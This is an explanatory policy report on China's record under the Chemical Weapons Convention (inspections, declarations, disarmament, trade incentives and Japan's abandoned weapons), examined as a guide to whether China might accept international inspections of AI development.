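# Why China's acceptance of chemical plant inspections may not predict its acceptance of AI inspections

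## What did China accept when it opened its chemical plants to inspectors?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and subjects its members' chemical industries to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), the treaty had 193 members as of July 2025, and China ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. By its government's count, China has since received more inspections than any other member.

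China has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times, and people who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence sometimes cite this as a reason to hope that China may one day let outsiders check AI development too. Those checks could cover the data centres, chips, training runs, models or records of the companies that build AI systems. How much the chemical record supports that hope depends partly on why China agreed to inspections in the 1990s and partly on what kind of inspections it accepted. The ones it has received are much closer to an auditor's visit than to a police search.

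### The ban, the lists and the declarations

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and many countries reserved a right to retaliate in kind. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned possession of germ weapons but provided no means of checking compliance. The CWC bans possession of chemical weapons and provides a means of checking. According to *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1996), members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and may not prepare their forces to use them. They must declare any weapons they hold and any weapons plants they have had since 1946, and destroy them within ten years of the treaty's start.

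The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon, including ones nobody has invented yet, unless its owner holds it for peaceful use, protection or a few other permitted purposes, and in amounts that fit those purposes. It therefore covers ordinary industry, which makes plastics with phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War.

Negotiators sorted the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, to decide which factories to watch and how closely. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect an inspection, sets out the rules for each schedule and for plants that make organic chemicals outside the schedules.

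| Category | What it covers | Sites open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no civilian use, such as sarin | Any declared production facility | 24 hours before the team enters the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use that could serve as weapons or their ingredients | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours |
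| Schedule 3 | Past weapons and ingredients that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Plants that could switch to toxic products | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |

Inspections start from what a government declares. For example, thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is one chemical step from mustard gas, is a Schedule 2 chemical. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government must declare any site with a plant that has made, processed or consumed more than 1 tonne of it in any of the past three years, or expects to next year. If the plant exceeds 10 tonnes, the site is open to inspection. The declaration lists the owner, address, building, plant capacity, tonnages, uses and the countries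 to which the site exports directly. Governments must report on each past year within 90 days of its end, and on plans for the coming year at least 60 days before it begins.

An office in China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs this system day to day, under a joint body of 17 government departments. China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Of these, 1,390 were above the threshold for inspection, about 28 per cent of all inspectable sites in the world.

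### One visit to a Schedule 2 plant

The OPCW chooses which sites to inspect, weighing the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts stored and how easily the plant could be converted to make weapons. It must choose in a way that keeps inspection dates unpredictable. It may carry out no more than two routine inspections of the same Schedule 2 site in a calendar year. In Britain, inspectors visit such sites every three to four years on average.

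The host government receives notice at least 48 hours before the team reaches the site and must acknowledge it within one hour. It cannot reject team members at that point, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's general rules allow it to refuse individual inspectors in advance without giving a reason. The team usually has two to four inspectors. Officials meet them at the airport, check their instruments against an approved list and get them to the site within 12 hours of landing.

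Managers then brief the team on the layout, products and safety rules for at most three hours. The inspectors agree on a plan with their hosts and walk through the declared plant. They may look at the raw material delivery areas, feed lines and flow meters, the outside of the reaction vessels, the pipes to storage, the control equipment and waste handling. They can ask to see the rest of the site, but how much they see there depends on an agreement between the OPCW and the government or, where none exists, on rules that let the host hide unrelated secrets. Plant staff operate the machinery, and a host representative takes any photographs. Inspectors may interview anyone who works there, but a government representative is present and can object to questions as irrelevant. The team can note a refusal in its report.

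Inspections only occasionally include sampling, most often at Schedule 2 sites. Site staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the government may keep a duplicate. The inspectors analyze the sample on site when possible. If a sample is sent off site, it goes to at least two laboratories chosen by the OPCW.

Inspectors spend much of their time comparing the plant's declaration with its production logs, invoices, import papers and waste records for the previous three years. They check whether the amount the plant made or bought matches the amount it used, sold, stored or lost. A gap could mean that someone has diverted material to a weapon. The inspectors have 96 hours to finish unless the government agrees to more.

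Within another 24 hours the team hands over its preliminary findings, and a government representative countersigns them. A final report follows within ten days of the inspection. It may contain only facts relevant to the convention, the government can attach its comments, and the OPCW keeps the report confidential. Small discrepancies are common, and companies correct them in a later declaration. The inspectors record an "uncertainty" if the records do not allow a balance or if they could not see enough. The OPCW's Director-General then asks the government to explain, and must inform the Executive Council, a body of member states, if doubts remain.

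The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events that check the contents of declarations. They are still intrusive, because foreign officials read a company's invoices and walk around its reactors, and the government cannot turn them away.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, which are much closer to searches. Any member that suspects another of cheating may demand one at any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The host may learn the location only 12 hours before the team lands. Nationals of the two countries may not serve on the team, though the accuser can send an observer. The US non-profit NTI notes in *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that the Executive Council can block the inspection by a three-quarters majority. The Council may do so only if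 it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

Even so, the host can delay access. It can reject the accuser's boundary around the site, propose a wider one, and argue about it for up to 24 hours at the airport and 72 more at the site. It must give access within 108 hours of the team's landing. With the 12 hours' notice before landing, that makes five days, the same warning that a bulk Schedule 3 plant gets before a routine visit. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits, photograph traffic and check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

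Once inspectors are inside, they negotiate with the host over what they will see. Under rules called managed access, the host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, including national security secrets. Staff may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals are present. They may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has kept from view serves no prohibited purpose, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

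Hosts can also take measures such as covering equipment or logging off computers during routine inspections, but the UK government tells companies to do so sparingly because doing it habitually breeds suspicion. These measures suit chemical inspections because an instrument can show whether a nerve agent is present without revealing what else the building is used for. In a data centre, inspectors would be there to see the same computers that a host might cover or log off.

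No member has initiated or received a challenge inspection, according to a version of the UK government's guide that dates from 2023 or later. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain nonetheless accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Britain relied on a Ukrainian national investigation and asked other members to support an OPCW inquiry into who was responsible.

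China accepted the same duty to admit challenge inspectors as every other member, because the convention allows no reservations to its articles. People who see the chemical record as a good sign can fairly cite that commitment, though China has never had to honour it.

### China's record

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) reports 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the total at 710 by March 2025. These are the Chinese government's own figures, but they have some outside support from UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament, which reports that the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024.

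China had received 621 inspections by April 2023, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Of these, 475 were of industry and other permitted chemical work, and 146 concerned chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China by 1945. The industrial figure is more informative, because the other 146 inspections checked the clean-up of another country's weapons, a clean-up that China wanted.

The 508 inspections are few for an industry of this size, averaging about 18 a year since 1997. Between April 2023 and the end of 2024, the count of industry inspections rose by 33, or about 20 a year, while the OPCW's worldwide target for 2024 was 200. If the Chinese counts from the two dates are comparable, China has more than a quarter of the world's inspectable sites but receives roughly a tenth of the inspections. At that pace, inspectors would need about 70 years to see each of its 1,390 sites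 once, and because they return to the riskier plants, they may never reach many of the others. China has shown no wish for more inspections, and in 2023 it told other OPCW members that any reform of industry checks should not add to the burden on companies and should take account of geographical balance.

China's record is still substantial. Chinese officials have gathered data from well over a thousand sites a year and received inspection teams across a very large country, often at two to five days' notice. In 2022, under pandemic controls, they accepted 15 industry inspections under a temporary arrangement with the OPCW. The OPCW has also had some access to the military. In June 2019 it made a technical visit to a small facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence, which belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences. The foreign ministry says every inspection has confirmed China's compliance,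 but outsiders cannot check this because the reports are confidential.

The record doesn't show how China would treat inspectors who arrived at a site it had not declared. That matters because a routine inspection tests only what a government has chosen to declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile, but Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, inspectors did not confirm the discovery of dozens of munitions Assad had hidden from them until May 2026, well over a year after his overthrow. Syria is a far worse case than anything in China's inspection record, but routine inspections have the same weakness in any country.

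China has also opposed giving the OPCW a larger role in assigning blame. In June 2018 it voted with 23 other members against a decision on the use of chemical weapons, and for five years in a row it voted against the OPCW's budget because the budget funded work to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It objected that the investigation team had no basis in the convention and could not be impartial.

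## What military capability did China give up?

By joining the CWC, China gave up the right to build or keep chemical weapons, and to retaliate with them after a chemical attack. It declared no stockpile, and by the 1990s its armed forces seem to have had little use for such weapons. Both conditions helped make the treaty easy for China to accept, but they are hard to separate, because an army that valued chemical weapons would probably have kept some.

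### What China declared

A country that joins the convention has 30 days to declare its weapons and its past weapons plants to the OPCW. It must also say whether it has sent or received equipment for making chemical weapons since 1946, according to the U.S. State Department's annual compliance report to Congress, the *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2011). It must declare former plants even if their owners have torn them down, and say when and how they were destroyed.

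China declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and had since dismantled it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview*, China declared small-scale plants for making chemical agents and has since verifiably destroyed them. *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opinion piece from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, says the destruction happened before China ratified the treaty. Both accounts could be true if China demolished the plants before ratification and the OPCW certified their destruction afterwards.

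Few countries have declared such plants. In spring 1998 the Arms Control Association, a US non-profit, listed eight in *States-Parties and Signatories to The Chemical Weapons Convention*: the United States, China, France, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Japan's plant had belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The number of declaring countries later rose to 14, with 97 plants between them. At the time of the 1998 count China, like Britain and France, had old plants to declare but no stockpile to destroy.

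China also kept its chemical defences. The convention lets members make and hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection, which includes testing masks and detectors against real agents. China has sent the OPCW an outline of its protection programme every year since 2002. *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*, part of China's implementation report for 2016, mentions two facilities that planned to make Schedule 1 chemicals the following year, one of them a 10 kg laboratory at China's chemical defence institute. The army therefore kept its chemists, its defence troops and a legal way to work with nerve agents, but lost the freedom to make them in quantity and load them into shells.

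### What a stockpile would have cost

Eight countries had chemical weapons to destroy and declared a combined 72,304 tonnes of agent (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW names seven of them: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States. The eighth asked the OPCW to withhold its name, but it appears to be South Korea. The 1998 count lists four countries with plans to destroy a stockpile, and of these, only South Korea is missing from the OPCW's list.

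The United States declared roughly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agent and Russia roughly 40,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total declared worldwide. PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, gives the American stockpile as 30,610 metric tons, but that figure appears to be in short tons, equal to about 27,800 tonnes.

The convention requires countries with chemical weapons to open military sites to inspectors. They must tell the OPCW where each depot is and what it contains, let inspectors check the inventory, and then let them monitor the destruction. The convention set a ten-year timetable for destroying the weapons, with interim targets of 1 per cent of the most dangerous ones after three years, 20 per cent after five and 45 per cent after seven. These countries must also pay for the destruction and, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who verify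 it.

The two large possessors, Russia and the United States, missed both the 2007 deadline and the 2012 one, the latest extension the convention allowed. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition in July 2023, and PolicyRisk puts the cost of the American programme at about $42 billion over three decades. In 2024, inspectors still made quarterly visits to a plant in Kentucky to verify the destruction of leftover waste. When the United States finished, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said it was the last country to do so, "far behind the time limit". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, called the remark misleading. OPCW members had agreed in 2011 to let the remaining possessors finish late.

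China avoided all of this by declaring that it had no stockpile, which also left the OPCW with nothing to count. Inspectors can check a declared depot against its inventory, but they would need a challenge inspection to investigate on site whether a country has an undeclared one. Most of China's inspections have therefore taken place at chemical companies, while inspectors in the United States and Russia spent years inside military depots.

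The exchange also suited China's security interests. The United States and Russia, both much stronger military powers, agreed to destroy about 68,000 tonnes of nerve and blister agent between them, while China gave up only a few small plants that it had already stopped using.

Countries with chemical weapons stockpiles could join the treaty, and the United States, Russia, India and South Korea all did so knowing that they would have to destroy theirs. Most members, 185 of 193, have declared no stockpile. Having none made joining easier for China. Its membership therefore does not show that it would let inspectors oversee the end of a programme it still wanted, because it had already closed the one it gave up.

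### Why the army could do without them

China's arms control record suggests that chemical weapons mattered far less to it than nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), describe the nuclear arsenal as a symbol of great-power status and, in Chinese eyes, the ultimate guarantor of sovereignty. China refused to negotiate any reduction in it. In the early 1980s Chinese officials said they would consider talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals, and by 1988 they were asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts first. By contrast, China accepted a complete ban on chemical weapons, with inspections, without waiting for anyone else to disarm.

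The Chinese government can accept a limit on something its military values, as it did when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Gill and Medeiros call this the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons under verifiable conditions, and the CWC the second. China signed the test ban despite its military scientists' deep reservations, under pressure from its neighbours and from developing countries, after a period in which it was the only country still testing. But the treaty did not require China to give up any existing weapons, and China signed only after completing a last test in July 1996. It had not ratified the treaty when it joined the CWC in April 1997.

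Nuclear weapons were also an imperfect substitute for chemical ones. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which, read literally, rules out a nuclear reply to a chemical attack. After 1997 it could not reply with gas either. It had to rely on conventional forces, protective equipment and other countries getting rid of their stocks. This may be one reason Chinese diplomats kept pressing those countries to destroy their stocks faster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012) records several examples. In July 1996 a Chinese delegate in The Hague criticized the United States and Russia for lacking commitment to destroying their stockpiles. China complained in a 2000 defence white paper that destruction was slow, and in 2008 it called on all possessors to meet the 2012 deadline.

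Gas had already lost much of its value against a prepared enemy. It injured about a million soldiers in the First World War and killed around 100,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons*, but armies have since acquired better masks, protective suits, detectors and antidotes. Troops who train with this equipment move more slowly and tire sooner under a gas attack, but most can keep fighting. The attacker's soldiers have to wear the same equipment to cross contaminated ground, and a change of wind can blow the gas back at them.

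Gas does the most harm to people without protection. China suffered this in roughly 2,000 Japanese chemical attacks between 1937 and 1945, which caused more than 80,000 casualties by some estimates. But the United States, the strongest military China might have had to fight in the 1990s, was well equipped against gas.

Chinese military publications treat chemical war mainly as something to defend against. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, set up its Anti-Chemical Warfare Corps in 1950 to prepare for nuclear and chemical attacks and accidents. In peacetime the corps also secures dangerous materials at civilian chemical plants and reactors. Xinhua, the state news agency, called it a defensive unit in the headline of a 2007 profile. In October 2008 a military programme on Chinese state television presented new training rules for the corps, with drills for responding to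 terrorist attacks and accidents and for handling the shells Japan had left behind. The stated aim was a force capable of "providing support in wartime and responding to emergencies in peacetime".

These public statements are weaker evidence than they look, because China made them after joining the convention, and any member would describe its chemical troops this way, whatever it was planning. The US Department of Defense provided somewhat better evidence in March 1999, when it told Congress that China had an advanced chemical warfare programme but described only defensive chemical training by Chinese forces. The department had good reason to mention any offensive exercises it knew of. By contrast, the PLA says openly that it wants AI in its command systems, sensors and weapons.

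### If the declaration was incomplete

American officials long doubted that China had declared everything. In 1991 a study sponsored by Congress had said that China probably possessed chemical weapons. The Pentagon's 1999 report said its inventory included "the full range of traditional chemical agents", along with rockets, bombs, sprayers and short-range missiles to deliver them. The State Department's compliance report for 2001 alleged an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and a possible undeclared stockpile. In March 2002 Carl Ford, Assistant Secretary of State for Intelligence and Research, told the Senate that China had advanced plans for chemical warfare. China's foreign ministry replied two days later that China had no chemical weapons.

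If these accusations were right, China gave up little by joining because it kept its weapons and counted on routine inspections never reaching them. The hundreds of inspections it has received would then show that a government can welcome inspectors and still hide weapons from them, and China would be less willing to be open than its record suggests. The claim that chemical weapons hardly mattered to the PLA would also be wrong, since China would have had little reason to risk exposure for weapons it considered useless.

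Other members have made incomplete declarations. Albania joined in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Myanmar declared no chemical weapons or former weapons plants when it joined in 2015. The United States believes that Myanmar made mustard gas near Tonbo in the 1980s and that some may still be there.

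The case against China has weakened since 2002, however. By 2005 the State Department said it lacked the information to decide whether China still had an offensive programme, although it thought China could mobilize its industry to make chemical weapons. In 2010 it could not confirm that China had fully explained its past activities. A year later it concluded that China had accurately declared its historical programme, including what it had produced and what had happened to it.

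The unclassified 2011 report mentions a dialogue with Beijing dating back to 1998 but does not explain in detail what changed. Its conclusion still deserves weight, because the government that reached it had large intelligence resources and had spent a decade arguing the opposite. If the conclusion is correct, China was more open than its critics expected, and accurately told an international body about an offensive weapons programme that it could have tried to hide.

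The treaty banning biological weapons is a useful comparison because it has no inspections. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department still says that nobody ever verified that China ended its old biological weapons programme, while China maintains that it never had an active one. The two cases differ in other ways, but the CWC at least made China submit a declaration that American officials could check against their own intelligence and raise in talks.

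Two gaps remained in 2011. The State Department thought that China might once have transferred chemical agents to an unnamed country, and did not expect China ever to provide information about it. The other gap concerned a spill of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, at a pharmaceutical factory that China had not declared. The spill is poor evidence of a weapons programme, because drug makers use nitrogen mustard as an intermediate. In the same report, the State Department described a Danish company that had made it for a children's cancer painkiller, in amounts above the convention's limit, until Denmark reported the matter itself.

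Newer American doubts concern research rather than old stockpiles. In 2021 the United States began saying it could not certify China's compliance, a milder finding than the formal certification of non-compliance it has issued against Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Report* (2022) cites scientists at a Chinese military institute who had shown interest in the military uses of pharmaceutical-based agents (drugs that could serve as weapons) and were making and testing some of them. It also cites military medical researchers' work on potent toxins.

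In late 2021 China joined Russia, Iran and Syria in objecting to an OPCW decision that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. It also called off two meetings with American officials about the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2025 the United States repeated its concern about China's research on these drugs.

The China section of the 2022 report contains no claim of a hidden stockpile. The research it describes fits in a few laboratories, and the convention permits such work if its purpose is protection. The dispute is therefore largely about the scientists' intent, which inspectors cannot determine from a chemical plant's production logs.

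## What would China's chemical exporters have lost outside the treaty?

The CWC also gave China a commercial reason to join, because members may not exchange certain chemicals with non-members. China exported about $10 billion of chemicals in 1997, and the bans would probably have affected only tens of millions of dollars of those exports each year. Staying out posed a greater risk to China's reputation as a supplier and to its future chemical sales.

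### The rules on trade with non-members

The convention's three schedules govern trade as well as inspections. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals. A member may transfer them only to another member, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by two OPCW officials, Rautenbach and Kumar, in a World Trade Organization book on export controls. These limits applied from the day the treaty took effect, but they affected almost no civilian trade because Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no civilian use.

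The restrictions on Schedule 2 chemicals matter more to industry. The list includes the ink solvent thiodiglycol and the flame retardant dimethyl methylphosphonate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has barred members from selling these chemicals to non-members or buying from them since 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. During those three years, a member could sell to a non-member whose government supplied an end-use certificate. The certificate had to state what the chemical was for, how much the buyer would receive and who would use it, and promise that nobody would turn it into a weapon or send it on to another country.

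In May 2000 members exempted some products containing a small amount of a Schedule 2 chemical, as well as consumer goods in retail packaging. So a non-member can probably still export ballpoint pens whose ink contains thiodiglycol, but not drums of thiodiglycol itself.

Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the seller's government to make sure the buyer will use them for peaceful purposes, partly by obtaining an end-use certificate. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies this rule to American exporters. Zanders and French (1999) point out in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that after five years, in 2002, members were to consider further measures, which could have tightened these limits. Two decades later, Rautenbach and Kumar still described a system of certificates, with no ban.

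| Category | Can a member sell to a non-member? | Can a member buy from a non-member? |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | No | No |
| Schedule 2 | With a certificate until April 2000, then no | Yes until April 2000, then no |
| Schedule 3 | Yes, with a certificate | Yes |
| Other organic chemicals | Yes | Yes |

The certificate rule for Schedule 3 applies only to what members sell. A Chinese producer of triethanolamine, an ingredient in cosmetics and cement, could therefore have kept exporting it to members as before. Chinese importers of Schedule 3 chemicals would have needed a certificate from their government. Chinese exporters would have lost a significant number of foreign customers only through the Schedule 2 ban.

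### A solvent maker outside the treaty

Suppose a Chinese factory makes 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. It sells 200 tonnes at home, 250 tonnes to countries that join the convention and 50 tonnes to countries that do not. Now suppose China had refused to join.

In 1997 the factory would have lost nothing, because its foreign customers could have gone on buying. Their governments would have reported the amounts to the OPCW, since members must declare their imports of each Schedule 2 chemical country by country. The OPCW would therefore have learned about part of the factory's output without China's help.

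The sales would still have been legal in 1998 and 1999, but customers would have known they had until April 2000 to find another supplier, and some would probably have switched early. Zanders and French counted 166 countries that had signed the convention by May 1998, 107 of which had also ratified it.

From 29 April 2000 the factory would have lost its remaining sales to members, up to 250 tonnes or half its output. It could have offered the surplus to Chinese buyers or to non-members, but the number of non-members was shrinking. By April 2002, 145 countries had ratified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). The loss might have closed a factory that depended on this one solvent, but it might have had little effect on a large company with hundreds of products.

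China could have ended the ban at any time by joining. The convention takes effect for a late member 30 days after it ratifies, so China could have waited until 30 March 2000 to ratify without any legal interruption to its exports. The trade rules gave China a reason to join within three years but little reason to join sooner, so they do not explain why it ratified four days before the convention took effect.

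### How much trade was at stake

American companies estimated what they would lose if the United States stayed outside the convention, which offers a rough guide to China's position. In 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which represented the larger US producers, was campaigning for ratification. Its president, Frederick Webber, warned of losing "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" in a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*, a collection of endorsements.

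The CMA's estimate grew as politicians repeated it. The White House's *Industry, business support CWC* put it at $500 million to $600 million a year, counting trade in both directions. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, also from the White House, changed this to $600 million in sales. At a Senate hearing in April 1997, recorded in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator John Kerry said $600 billion, though he presumably meant million, since the industry's total annual sales were about $365 billion.

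The Republican Policy Committee's *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a briefing that leaned towards the treaty's critics, cited a CMA estimate that staying out of the treaty would put at most $227 million of US exports a year at risk, or 0.38 per cent of all US chemical exports. Up to $426 million of imports could also suffer. The committee had a political interest in making the loss look small, but its percentage fits the figure Webber gave the Senate, over $60 billion in chemical exports.

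China's chemical industry was much smaller than America's but growing fast. Its chemical exports rose from about $3.7 billion in 1990 to $10.2 billion in 1997, according to Chinese customs statistics. If the bans had covered the same share of them as of American exports, China would have lost about $39 million a year at 1997 levels, or around 0.02 per cent of its total exports of about $183 billion.

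This estimate could be far off, because the two countries made different products and China may have sold relatively more Schedule 2 chemicals than the United States did. But for the loss to reach $1 billion, the banned trade would have had to be about a tenth of China's chemical exports, roughly 25 times the American share.

China may have worried more about losing imports than exports. It bought nearly twice as many chemicals abroad in 1997 as it sold there, and judging by the American figures, the bans affected imports more than exports. Republican critics of the treaty argued that US companies could make whatever they could no longer import. Chinese industry was less advanced and might have found that harder, at least for specialized Schedule 2 products.

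China now exports more than $200 billion of chemicals a year. If the same share were at risk as in the American case, more than $750 million of exports would be at risk. A government planning for growth in 1997 therefore had more to protect than that year's sales, but even the later sum is a tiny part of China's total exports of over $3 trillion.

The trade rules also do not affect most of the plants that inspectors can visit. William Reinsch, then US Under Secretary of Commerce, told the Senate hearing that over 90 per cent of the roughly 2,000 American sites that had to file declarations made only unscheduled organic chemicals. The convention does not restrict trade in these. If China's industry has a similar mix, most of the sites it opened to inspection would have kept their foreign customers even if China had stayed outside the treaty.

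Outside the treaty, China would also have been in a group with Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. They were among 17 countries, excluding small island states, that had not signed by May 1998, according to Zanders and French. The White House described the trade restrictions as "designed to pressure rogue states to join". Foreign firms might have become warier of buying any chemicals from China, or of building plants there, even where the convention allowed it.

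Gill and Medeiros offer some support for reputation as a motive. They link China's more cooperative arms control policy in the early to mid-1990s to its effort to repair its image after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and gain a larger role in the world economy. However, their case studies cover the nuclear test ban, arms sales to Iran and military openness, so they are only indirect evidence about the CWC.

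The history of the nuclear test ban also suggests that a small trade loss alone would not have persuaded China to join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Japan suspended grant aid to China after a Chinese nuclear test in May 1995 and kept it frozen for the rest of the year. Some analysts believe China then called off a test planned for that autumn, but it tested again in July 1996 before stopping. Still, the test ban was a much harder choice for China than the CWC, and a modest incentive can matter when a government has little reason to refuse.

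### Why China could not trade around the ban

If only a few countries had joined the convention, a Chinese exporter could have sold to the rest. But more than 145 had signed by August 1993, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. The convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect. The office expected them by July 1994, but the 65th came at the end of October 1996. The convention would then take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, whether or not China joined.

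Each country that joined also made staying out more expensive for the others, because they would lose a potential customer and have to compete with another country that had access to markets they would lose.

Once the ban on Schedule 2 trade began, member governments could not let their companies buy these chemicals from non-members or sell to them, however important the relationship. Reinsch told the Senate that even America's allies would have to restrict trade with the United States if it stayed out. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed ratification, conceded in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that American exporters would face stricter limits outside the treaty. Since the ban would have applied to the United States, China had little reason to expect an exemption.

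American membership was in doubt until the last week before the 29 April 1997 deadline. The United States had about a third of the world's chemical production capacity, and if both countries had stayed out, China could have gone on trading chemicals freely with it. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and China ratified the next day. Beijing may have been waiting for Washington, but both governments faced the same deadline, so the dates alone don't show whether it was. Russia did not ratify until November.

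### When free trade is a reason to join

Under Article XI, members of the convention also promise to carry it out without hampering one another's economic or technological development. They may not keep restrictions among themselves that conflict with the convention and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Many developing countries read this as a right to buy chemicals, equipment and technology. Zanders and French, who worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, asked why this promise mattered a great deal to some governments and not at all to others.

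Zanders and French concluded that the importance of Article XI depends on what chemical weapons mean for a country's security. If nobody in a region has or fears them, a government gains little safety by joining the convention but still has to pay for declarations and inspections. It needs some other benefit, and Article XI may be the only one. Zanders and French found this pattern in Central Africa, where several governments stressed the article when explaining why they had signed. Cameroon and Kenya, which both linked the convention strongly to their economic development, had already ratified it.

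The promise of access to solvents and flame retardants is irrelevant to a government that thinks it needs chemical weapons to survive. Several Arab states had pursued such weapons to deter Israel, which had nuclear weapons, and would not give up the option unless Israel signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt refused to sign the CWC, and Israel signed but did not ratify it.

Trade can be decisive for countries on the edge of such a conflict. The Arab League had urged its members to stay out of the treaty until they had resolved their other disputes with Israel. But three members, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, were far from the front line and, with South Africa, did most of Africa's trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. All three ratified, which protected that trade from the coming ban.

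Zanders and French also describe rivals who hold chemical weapons mainly to deter each other. Neither gains an advantage if both disarm, so they can negotiate about these weapons separately from the rest of their arsenals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1989. Economic benefits may then make an agreement more attractive, but the rivals could reach one without them.

Zanders and French mention China only in passing, so placing it in this scheme requires judgement. China had a serious rivalry with nearby Taiwan. They name the two as a possible regional conflict and note that other governments had repeatedly linked Taiwan with a chemical weapons programme. Yet China's army seems to have had little use for gas, and the largest foreign stockpiles were due for destruction. Zanders and French also observe that China and Belgium could probably agree on the convention's security benefits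 more easily than Iran and Iraq could.

China was therefore closer to Morocco than to Egypt, because it had some trade to protect and no strong military reason to stay out. It also had more to gain in security than Cameroon did, so Article XI is unlikely to have been its only motive. Article XI turned out to help trade less than many developing countries had hoped, because the Australia Group, an export control arrangement that China criticised, kept restricting sales to treaty members and non-members alike.

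Trade could work as an incentive only because chemical weapons mattered so little to China's army. If its generals had valued nerve gas as much as Syria's did, a loss of $39 million a year would hardly have changed their minds. Even in the United States, where the chemical industry lobbied openly for the treaty, Senator Chuck Hagel told the hearing that he would vote on national security grounds and that commercial concerns mattered far less. Offering AI chips in exchange for inspections would face the same problem if China's leaders thought AI could decide a war.

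## What did the treaty give China against Japan?

The CWC also gave China a legal claim against Japan, whose army left large numbers of gas shells in China at the end of the Second World War. Japan must destroy them and pay for the work, and OPCW inspectors check the results. By the end of February 2026 Japan had destroyed almost 150,000 items, but it has missed four deadlines, and China has been able to do little about the delays except complain publicly.

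### The weapons left in 1945

Estimates of how often Japanese forces used gas in China between 1937 and 1945 vary widely. Evans (1997), in *Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*, reports counts from 889 to 2,900 attacks and an estimate of 10,000 Chinese deaths. China (2023) told the OPCW that 1,241 documented uses had caused more than 200,000 casualties. Other estimates put casualties at about 80,000.

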